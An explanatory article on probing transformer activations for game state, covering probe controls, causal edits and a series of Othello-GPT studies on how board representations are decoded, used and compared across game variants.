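# Probing transformers for game state and awareness of other agents

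## What a probe is and what its score can show

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. If a network has received only the written moves of a board game, and a probe can tell from its activations which piece stands on which square, then the activations carry information about the board. Researchers have probed networks that play games, networks that predict what several interacting players will do, and language models that read about people who know different things.

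Part of the interest in probes comes from a dispute about what a network learns when it is trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes one view that such networks memorise surface statistics, a long list of correlations, and another that they build some internal model of the process that produces the sequences. A probe may help settle the dispute, but how directly depends on what else could have produced the same score.

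### From tokens to activations

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be single moves in a network that learns from game records. The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The stream only carries information between layers, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

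A standard layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its heads works out how much weight every position should give to the others, takes a weighted sum of vectors read from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The second block, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately. Write h_l for the residual stream after layer l. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the computation as

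```
h'_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l(h_(l-1))
h_l  = h'_l + MLP_l(h'_l)
```

h_l is therefore the embedding h_0 plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks so far. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

In a network that predicts the next token, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at the twentieth move therefore depends only on the first twenty moves, which makes it a natural place to look for the game position after those moves. But this vector is a sum that starts from the input, h_0, so some of what a probe finds deep in the network may just be the input carried forward.

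### Running a probe

Suppose the concept is whether a given square is empty, black or white after each move of a game. A program replays every game and computes the true answer after each move, which gives the labels. The researcher runs the same games through the network and records the activation at one chosen layer for each move. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the pairs of activation and label (Li and colleagues used 80%), keeping the network's own weights fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

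A linear probe uses only a weighted sum:

```
p = softmax(W h + b)
```

Here h is the activation, and W has one row of weights for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts W and b so that the true labels get high probability. A two-layer probe puts a hidden layer in between:

```
p = softmax(W2 ReLU(W1 h + b1) + b2)
```

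ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and this nonlinear step lets the probe combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. The extra layer also makes the probe much bigger. For an activation of 512 numbers and three possible answers, a linear probe has 1,539 adjustable parameters, and a two-layer probe with 100 hidden units has 51,603.

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the linear version the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, one of several papers from those years with much the same idea. They worked on convolutional networks for images and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of a probe that predicted the object in the picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

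A layer cannot add information about the picture that the picture did not contain, but Alain and Bengio explain that it can change the information's form. The raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain the lion, but a person could not readily recognize it from them. Similarly, a full list of a game's moves determines the board, so a probe measures how easily a model of the probe's kind can extract the board. A linear score has some extra interest because the layers of a transformer also read the residual stream through linear maps. If a linear probe can extract a fact, the next layer could too, but the score does not show whether it does.

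Games suit probing because the labels are exact. For a board game, a short program can give the true state for as many inputs as researchers need. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that work on language has mostly had to rely on existing annotated datasets, often in English and limited to certain properties. The rules of a game also determine which moves would be legal if one piece were different, which matters when researchers alter activations. Even with games, researchers have to decide in advance which fact to look for.

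Researchers probe networks for several kinds of facts. Game state means the facts that define a position in a game, such as whether a white disc is on a particular square, whether or not they appear in the network's input. A latent variable affects the data but never appears in the input, such as the skill of a chess player whose moves the network is given. The moves fully determine the board position but are only evidence of skill, so even the best possible probe for skill may score well under 100%. In probing, awareness of other agents means decodable information about another agent's intentions, abilities, knowledge or private information, and does not imply consciousness. For example, a card-playing network meets this definition if a probe can tell better than chance whether the opponent holds an ace.

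### Three claims behind one score

A good score can support three different claims. The weakest is that the information can be decoded, meaning that a probe of this kind can recover the fact from the model's activations on new data. Accuracy on held-out examples tests this claim, provided there is a baseline for comparison. Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8 without one.

A stronger claim is that the network computed the fact rather than copying it from the input. In Othello, a board game in which discs change colour during play, a square is occupied exactly when it belongs to the starting position or appears in the list of moves. A probe that predicts which squares are occupied may therefore only be recovering that list. A disc's colour takes more computation to recover because it depends on every later move that flipped the disc. Testing the claim requires comparing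 the probe's score with the score that simple features of the input already achieve, which Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the floor.

Even a perfect probe score cannot establish the strongest claim, that the network uses the fact when it produces its output. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. To test whether the network uses a fact, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

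### Checking the score

The simplest control is to train the same probe on a network of the same shape with random weights and compare the scores. Probes on random networks often do well. In Alain and Bengio's small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through untrained layers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports nearly equal scores for trained and untrained language networks. A linear probe for each word's part of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on the second layer of ELMo, a recurrent network that represents words in context, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network fed with ELMo's basic word vectors.

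Probes can score well on a random network because its layers scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe that can identify a word can usually predict its part of speech. Transformers have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, since their residual stream includes the embedding even before training. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between the probe's scores on the trained and random networks. When the gap is small, though, it is hard to tell whether training contributed nothing or the probe reached the same answers another way.

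Hewitt and Liang's main proposal, the control task, tests the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the real task's 45 tags and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the true labels minus accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the true labels and 70% on the random ones has a selectivity of 25 points.

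Their own figures, from ELMo's first layer, are close to that:

| Probe | True labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by only a tenth of a point, and it let the probe learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Selectivity also helps interpret the tie between ELMo and the untrained network. A linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 points on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained network.

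One weakness of control tasks is that they need inputs that recur, as words do, and whole board positions mostly don't. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond properties of single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to adapt it. The paper uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting where in the chain a state came from. One control therefore gives all states at the same position in the chain the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance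 and 1 is perfect. In a game, the obvious counterpart to position in the chain is the move number, which by itself gives a good deal of information about how full the board is.

Selectivity also rests on a weak assumption, that activations contain nothing useful for predicting the arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. The probe ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Arbitrary word labels are easier to learn from activations that preserve word identity well, so low selectivity does not always reflect a flaw in the probe.

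Description-length probing measures how much effort it takes a probe to reach its accuracy, rather than the accuracy itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) frames this as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are n labels of K kinds, a code that learns nothing needs n log2 K bits. In the online version, Alice sends a small first batch with that code. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next one, retraining on everything sent so far after each batch. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log2 p bits, so the whole message is short if the probe learns to predict the labels well from the early batches.

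Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the length actually reached. Labelling one square as empty, black or white in 10,000 positions takes about 15,850 bits with the uniform code. If the online code needs 3,170, compression is 5. A value above 1 means that the probe found some regularity linking activations to labels, unless the gain comes only from uneven label frequencies, which the uniform code ignores. In a game, if a square is empty 90% of the time and otherwise equally often black or white, the label frequencies alone give a compression of about 2.8, even if the activations contain no information about the square.

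Compression can also be high for arbitrary labels and for partly random networks. On ELMo's first contextual layer, Voita and Titov measured an online compression of 53 for real parts of speech and almost 10 for arbitrary labels. In a separate comparison, a version of ELMo with randomised upper layers reached 38.5, against 58.8 for the trained one. A compression above 1 therefore shows very little, and the useful comparison is again with control labels and random networks. The measure is more stable than accuracy, which ranked two of ELMo's layers differently depending on the random seed, while description length kept them in the same order. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary labels than for the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the arbitrary labels took more data to send (302 kilobits against 173).

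### Changing the activations

All these controls concern the probe and the information available to it. To find out whether the network uses a fact, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes in a way consistent with the decoded meaning. This test is called a causal intervention and has a few forms.

One is erasure. If a linear probe separates two classes along a direction w, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it,

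```
h_new = h − (h·w / |w|²) w
```

and lets the network carry on from there. Elazar and colleagues, who called the method amnesic probing, repeated the step with fresh probes to remove what the earlier ones had missed. Another form, activation patching, takes the part of the activation that the probe reads and swaps in its counterpart from a different input. A third nudges the activation until the probe reports a different fact. Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT, a transformer that had learned from Othello move lists, and checked whether its predicted moves became the legal ones for the altered board.

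Early results from language models suggest that probes find features the model uses in some cases but not in others, so use has to be tested separately for each property. As Belinkov recounts, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily hurt the model's predictions much, and concluded that probes do not always find such features.

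An intervention can also mislead. If the output stays the same after erasure, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another path, so Barez and colleagues warn against treating a null result as proof that the network doesn't use the information. If the output changes, the erasure may have removed other information too. To address that risk, Feder and colleagues trained a language model to lose one property while a second probe monitored the properties it was meant to keep.

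## Othello: a board recovered from a list of moves

Li and colleagues chose Othello as a test case because it has simple rules but far too many possible games to memorise. Black and White take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs flip to the colour of the player who moved. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

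Because discs flip, the board is hard to work out from the list of moves. Each square is named by its row letter and column number. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 sits between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can turn it back by playing C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal to E4, or can play E6 and leave D5 black. In another game, C6 may not affect D5, because it flips D5 only if the discs around it have the right colours at that moment. A weighted sum of the moves would give C6 the same effect on D5 every time. A square's colour is therefore a nonlinear function of the move list, although a weighted sum is enough to tell whether the square is empty.

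### What Othello-GPT learned from moves alone

Othello-GPT has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The input doesn't include the board, the colours of the discs or the fact that C4 is next to B4.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On new games, the championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the synthetic network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, they trained a further network on 20 million synthetic games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree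 from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a classifier for each of the 64 tiles to predict from the activations whether the tile was empty, black or white. These are the error rates at three of the eight layers:

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random weights | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Linear | Championship | 24.2% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
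| Linear | Synthetic | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| Two-layer | Random weights | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| Two-layer | Championship | 12.8% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| Two-layer | Synthetic | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes on the trained network had an error of 20.4% on their best layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, but linear probes on a random network also beat that baseline. If a probe with 20.4% error identified every empty tile correctly, it would still get the colour wrong on about 39% of the discs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

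The two-layer probes cut the error on the synthetic network to 1.7% but hardly changed it on the random network. So even with a hidden layer, a probe could not work out the colours from the random network's scrambled encoding of the moves, and the trained network had probably already computed much of this information. The random network gives only a rough estimate of how much of the board can be recovered from the moves alone. A later re-scoring of these probes measures that more directly.

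### Editing the internal board

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues nudged the activations towards an altered board B' that differed in one tile. Each step of the edit was

```
x' = x − α ∂L(p(x), B')/∂x
```

where x is the activation, p(x) is the probe's answer, L measures how far that answer is from B', and α sets the size of the step. This is the usual training procedure turned around, with the probe fixed and the activation adjusted.

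The researchers edited the activation at the latest move, let the network compute the next layer, and edited again, for five layers in a row. A single edit was unlikely to work because later layers also read activations that still reflect the old board. In one example, the network restored the disc's original colour in the layer after the first edit, and the new colour held only after further edits.

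The test compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves as errors. In 1,000 cases where legal play could reach the altered board, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without an edit. In another 1,000 cases where legal play could not reach the board, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. The unreachable boards are the harder test because the network cannot have memorised which moves follow them. The later layers seem to work out legal moves from something like a board.

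Li and colleagues used the same edits to find which tiles matter to a given prediction. They changed each tile in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the synthetic network, the important tiles were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other tiles also mattered, which is consistent with its training on moves that experts chose for strategic reasons.

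The edits left some doubt about how the network represents the board. They could work even if the network stores no colours, because a gradient search can alter anything that affects the probe's output, including simpler features from which the probe itself computes the colour.

### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the synthetic network and changed the labels. They labelled each tile by whether its disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), with "empty" as before. A linear probe was now enough:

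| Method | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Most common label for each tile and move number, no activations | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The new probe reached 99% by the middle of the network. To see why the labels matter so much, follow the disc on C5 through the first two moves of a game:

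| Latest move | Next to play | Colour of C5 | Relative label of C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | Black | Yours |
| White plays E6 | Black | Black | Mine |

White's move doesn't touch C5, yet its relative label changes because the turn has passed to Black. Now suppose that the activations contain a number s, which is +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number t, which is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when s and t have the same sign. A linear probe for "black" computes as + bt + c and has to come out positive in those two cases and negative in the other two:

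```
 a + b + c > 0      −a − b + c > 0      (so c > 0)
 a − b + c < 0      −a + b + c < 0      (so c < 0)
```

No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can satisfy them because it can combine s with t, which is probably what the earlier two-layer probes did. The linear probes therefore failed because of the choice of labels, and Nanda and colleagues warn against assuming that a network uses the categories a person would.

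The relative encoding suits the task. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so the model can use the same weights for both players. But "mine" and "yours" only record whose disc is on a tile, so they don't count as awareness of another agent in the sense used for probes. The players in the synthetic games move at random, so they have no plans for a probe to decode.

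The random-network baseline is weak. Linear probes on a random network scored only 34% to 37%, well below the 61.8% that a guess achieves without using any activations. A well-trained probe should at least match that guess, so the gap between the random network and the trained network's 99.6% exaggerates the effect of training the network.

The causal evidence is better. Because the probe is linear, each label on each tile has its own direction w in the residual stream, and an edit is a single addition:

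```
x' = x + α w
```

To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that tile at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the gradient edits. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Because this method involves no search, the edit is much less likely to succeed by accident. It did have to be applied at enough layers, perhaps because later layers still had access to unedited information or partly reversed the change.

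Linear directions also let researchers trace how the model computes the board. The "empty" direction mostly records which squares have been played. Attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to later positions, and their output for a played square points almost opposite to that square's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). Accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% before the first attention block to 98.9% after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is useful for computing "mine" and "yours".

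Another probe identified the tiles that had just flipped. Its F1 score, which balances missed tiles against false alarms, peaked at about 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such tile made the model's predictions mostly fit the board as it would be if that tile hadn't flipped, with 0.486 errors against 1.686 without the edit. Othello-GPT has to compute the flips largely in parallel, because working out the board one move at a time would take up to 60 layers and it has eight.

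Nanda and colleagues also found that the network does not rely only on the board to predict legal moves. They recorded the first layer at which the probes got all 64 tiles right and the first layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the whole board right, and this happened more often towards the end. An empty tile is more likely to be legal as the board fills up, so the network may be using a simpler check. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network apparently uses the board as well.

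### A board, or many local rules?

The network may compute the board in so few layers, and get from the board to a move, by using a large collection of local rules, a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in the second layer, found earlier by Lin and colleagues, that follows such a rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the player who just moved. The rule will often be right, because a disc on A4 may well trap the discs below it. But it doesn't depend on their colours, so other parts of the network have to correct it when it is wrong.

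Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the board state, the latest move and the tiles that had just flipped. The trees were at most four questions deep, so a tree that fits well amounts to a short list of conditions, such as C0 being empty, D1 being "theirs" and E2 being "mine". In the sixth layer (layer 5, counting from 0), 913 of the 2,048 neurons had trees that explained more than 70% of the variation in their activations.

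A tree could fit a neuron that has no effect on the output, so the researchers also tested whether the well-fitted neurons mattered. When they replaced these neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy, particularly in the sixth and seventh layers.

Singh and colleagues ran a finer test on squares that can become legal in more than one way. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that make it legal, for instance one along a diagonal and one along a row. They silenced the neurons matched to the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the second was. Excluding squares in or next to the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with the first pattern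 and 7.9% of those with the second. It fell below a hundredth in 7.7% and 0.76%, respectively. The neurons seem to implement the rules their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so something else was supporting it.

Part of this may lie outside single neurons. Singh and colleagues point to work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow rules of this kind. Neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis, which is one reason to try sparse autoencoders on the same network.

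Whether local rules count against an internal board depends on what a world model is. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. By that definition, a network can have a world model and compute it with thousands of untidy rules. The trees support this reading. They take the board as input, and they fitted about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the board read from the network's activations instead of the true board.

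The architecture also affects how the computation looks, because any method that checks all squares at once will look like many separate local checks, even if a short program could generate the whole list. The main question is then whether the rules together produce the right board in unfamiliar positions. The edits to impossible boards suggest that the step from board to moves works well in such positions. They provide less evidence about the step from moves to board, because the edit supplies the board.

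### Tests that don't use a probe

Another approach is to look only at the network's predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows that legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

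Their own tests look further ahead. If two different openings lead to the same board, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test checks whether the network agrees. If two openings lead to different boards, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other, though it may be several moves long. The distinction test checks whether the network can tell them apart. It uses the boundary between two boards, meaning the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second:

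```
recall    = share of the true boundary that the network
            allows after opening 1 but not after opening 2
precision = share of the network's own boundary that is
            really legal after opening 1 but not after opening 2
```

A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every move in it more than a small threshold probability.

In the paper's main example, transformers learned from lists of directions through Manhattan. For the transformer trained on random walks, a linear probe recovered the current intersection 99% of the time, but the model's predictions were still incoherent, with a compression score of only 0.50 out of 1.

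On Othello, the result depended on the training data. The synthetic network did well on both tests, but the championship network did badly on both and failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of each network's chosen moves with other legal ones. The synthetic network still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately.

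This 2024 result supports the mine/yours finding for the network in which it was made, but weakens any general claim about learning from game records. The championship network learned to predict what strong players do, so it may give a move a low probability because the move is bad rather than illegal, and the order of the moves may carry information about who is playing. That might explain part of the compression failure, but it is a poor explanation for illegal moves after a detour. A plainer explanation is that the network had far fewer games to learn from and rarely saw odd positions. Probes had already shown a gap between the two networks, with an error of 9.4% for the best layer of the championship network and 1.7% for the synthetic one.

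A follow-up is less favourable to synthetic training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that has learned Othello falls back on the board when it learns something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small number of examples, and looked at its answers for other move sequences. They repeated this with many random labellings. If the network relies on the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformers scored as follows:

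| Starting point | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict moves did not improve results on the first measure and worsened them on the second. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. After Mamba networks, which use a recurrent design instead of attention, had learned to predict moves, the researchers trained them to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves, so the networks had recovered enough of the board for their original task.

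These findings are compatible with the 2023 probe results. A probe tests whether the board can be decoded from fixed activations, whereas further training changes the network and may lead it to rely on whatever feature is easiest to use, such as the legal moves. Also, with 99.6% accuracy per tile, the whole board would be right only about 77% of the time if errors were independent across the 64 tiles.

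It is also unclear how good these newly trained networks were. The 2025 paper says in one place that about 90% of their top predictions were legal, and in another that nearly 100% were. The original synthetic network was wrong once in 10,000 predictions. If the lower figure is right, the comparison uses networks that were worse than the original at predicting legal moves. The result still counts against a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from Othello-GPT, that a network which has learned to predict moves will build anything else it learns about the game on its representation of the board.

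Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reached a much more positive conclusion with a different method. They worried that probes pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges the board as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, some from scratch and some after pretraining on text. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Asking for two moves in a row raised the error rate to between 2.8% and 6.2%. On the championship games, two-move error rates ranged from 21.9% to 37.2%. Pretraining on text often made the models worse at Othello.

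Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' internal representations. For each pair, they learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's and measured how well the two matched on test games. The cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 99% accuracy. They take this as stronger evidence for a shared internal board than the earlier probes provided.

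That seems too strong. The models in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained from scratch on synthetic games still made illegal predictions between 24% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not a reliable representation of the board. The models also read the same moves, and two networks could match well just by retaining information about those moves. The study doesn't compare the reported similarities with those between untrained networks, which would help separate these explanations. It does show that learning legal Othello doesn't depend on one particular architecture. Singh and colleagues also mention probing work by Hazineh and colleagues, who found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks.

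### One network, several sets of rules

So far each network had learned a single game, so its board could be tied closely to the rules and tokens of that game. Chawla and colleagues trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two games, with 20 million sequences from each. Besides classic Othello, they used three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line.
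- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board. The starting position is different too, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs.
- Iago has the rules of classic Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square.

They trained separate linear mine/yours/empty probes for the two games in each mixture and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They also looked for the rotation that best aligned one set of directions with the other. Even random directions reach a similarity of about 0.68 after such a rotation, so only higher values are informative.

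| Classic compared with | Similarity as found | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | About 0.95 | Slightly higher |
| DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |

The match with NoMidFlip is not very surprising, since the two games produce the same state on many tiles. The Iago result is more interesting because the classic and Iago directions look unrelated but nearly coincide after a rotation, so the network gives the two boards the same internal layout. Chawla and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the network classic games and applying one fixed rotation to the activations at a single layer, which produced nearly perfect predictions for the corresponding Iago games. This worked at every layer except the last. Without the rotation, the predictions were much worse than uniform guessing.

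Another experiment on NoMidFlip and DelFlank used the classic probe's directions to edit the board during a game of the variant. The predictions changed to fit the new board nearly as well as with the variant's own probe, even for DelFlank, where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. This is good evidence that the network reuses one board for both games, but it doesn't show that the two boards are identical. The edits could have worked without an exact match, because a vector with a similarity of 0.67 still has two thirds of its length along the right direction, and the experiment added a fairly large vector at all eight layers.

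Many openings are legal in both classic Othello and NoMidFlip but leave different discs on the board. The two probes' directions differed most on the tiles where the two games' boards often conflicted. By the last layer, the probability of a conflict accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed.

The network also represents which game it is probably in. In the first four layers, a linear probe for this did no better than a baseline given only the moves and their order. From the fifth layer on, it was about 90% accurate. Chawla and colleagues traced the signal to the fourth layer's MLP, one attention head in the fifth layer and the fifth layer's MLP. To test these parts, they took openings that fitted both games and measured the probability on moves legal in only one of them. Moves legal only in the classic game had 48% of that probability. Pushing the three parts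 towards classic raised the share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. Pushing the next most important head in the fifth layer in the same way made no difference.

With DelFlank, by contrast, the network in effect represented the classic board when longer sequences were legal in both games. Such sequences are rare. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both games at move 10. When Chawla and colleagues tested such sequences, the classic probe was about 99% accurate at the fifth layer and the DelFlank probe only 67%. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, while the same push at the fifth layer had almost no effect on the predicted moves. These results come from equal mixtures of two games in one size of network, so they don't show what happens when one game is rare or when there are many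 games.

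## Othello again: how much of the board the moves already give away

A random network gives only a rough baseline for the Othello probes. Garg instead measures how much of the board one can predict from the moves without working out any flips, then re-scores the 2022 and 2023 probes against that baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scores very well, but the one for black and white does no better than a summary of who played where.

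### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To score a probe this way, a researcher chooses a target T, such as the state of one square, and a restricted set of inputs O, such as the move number and the square's position. The floor is the best score that any predictor could reach from O. The ceiling is the best score from I, which is everything the network received. When T is a number, both are shares of its variance:

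```
floor    = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)
ceiling  = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)
headroom = ceiling − floor
U        = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

Var(T | O) is the variance left in T for someone who knows O. For categories such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score U is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling.

A probe can beat the ceiling only by chance in a finite test, because the network computes its activations from I. A probe can fall below the floor if the network has discarded simple information or the probe can't extract it. A probe's score must exceed the floor to count as evidence that the activations provide more than O.

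The same raw score can mean different things on this scale, depending on the floor. Garg probed a network trained on gene activity and got raw scores of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

Headroom can also vanish. Suppose T depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, which the network has to infer from the rest of its input, X. Garg proves two upper bounds:

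```
headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)
headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))
```

In the first bound, L(O) is the steepest rate at which T changes with Z. If T hardly depends on Z, knowing Z adds little and the floor rises to the ceiling. For example, a corner disc in Othello can never flip, because no line has room for a disc on both sides of it, so it always keeps the colour of the player who placed it. A perfect probe score on a corner therefore doesn't show whether the network computes flips.

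The second bound covers the case where T depends on Z but the input reveals little about Z. M is the most that Z can change T, and MI is the information that X gives about Z beyond what O gives. When MI is small, the ceiling is close to the floor. After two moves in a chess game, for instance, hardly anyone could tell how strong the players are, so a probe for their strength would score badly however good the network was.

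### Three summaries of the moves

For Othello, Garg used the network that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games, and ran it on 1,000 games of random legal play. Eight positions from each game and 64 squares per position gave 512,000 cases. The floors come from decoders (mostly boosted decision trees) that received one of three summaries of the moves, each containing the one before it:

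| What the decoder receives | Accuracy, all squares | Accuracy, occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Also whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and the distance to the latest move | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Always answering "empty" scores 0.46. The first baseline is consistent with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing the most common label for each tile and move number.

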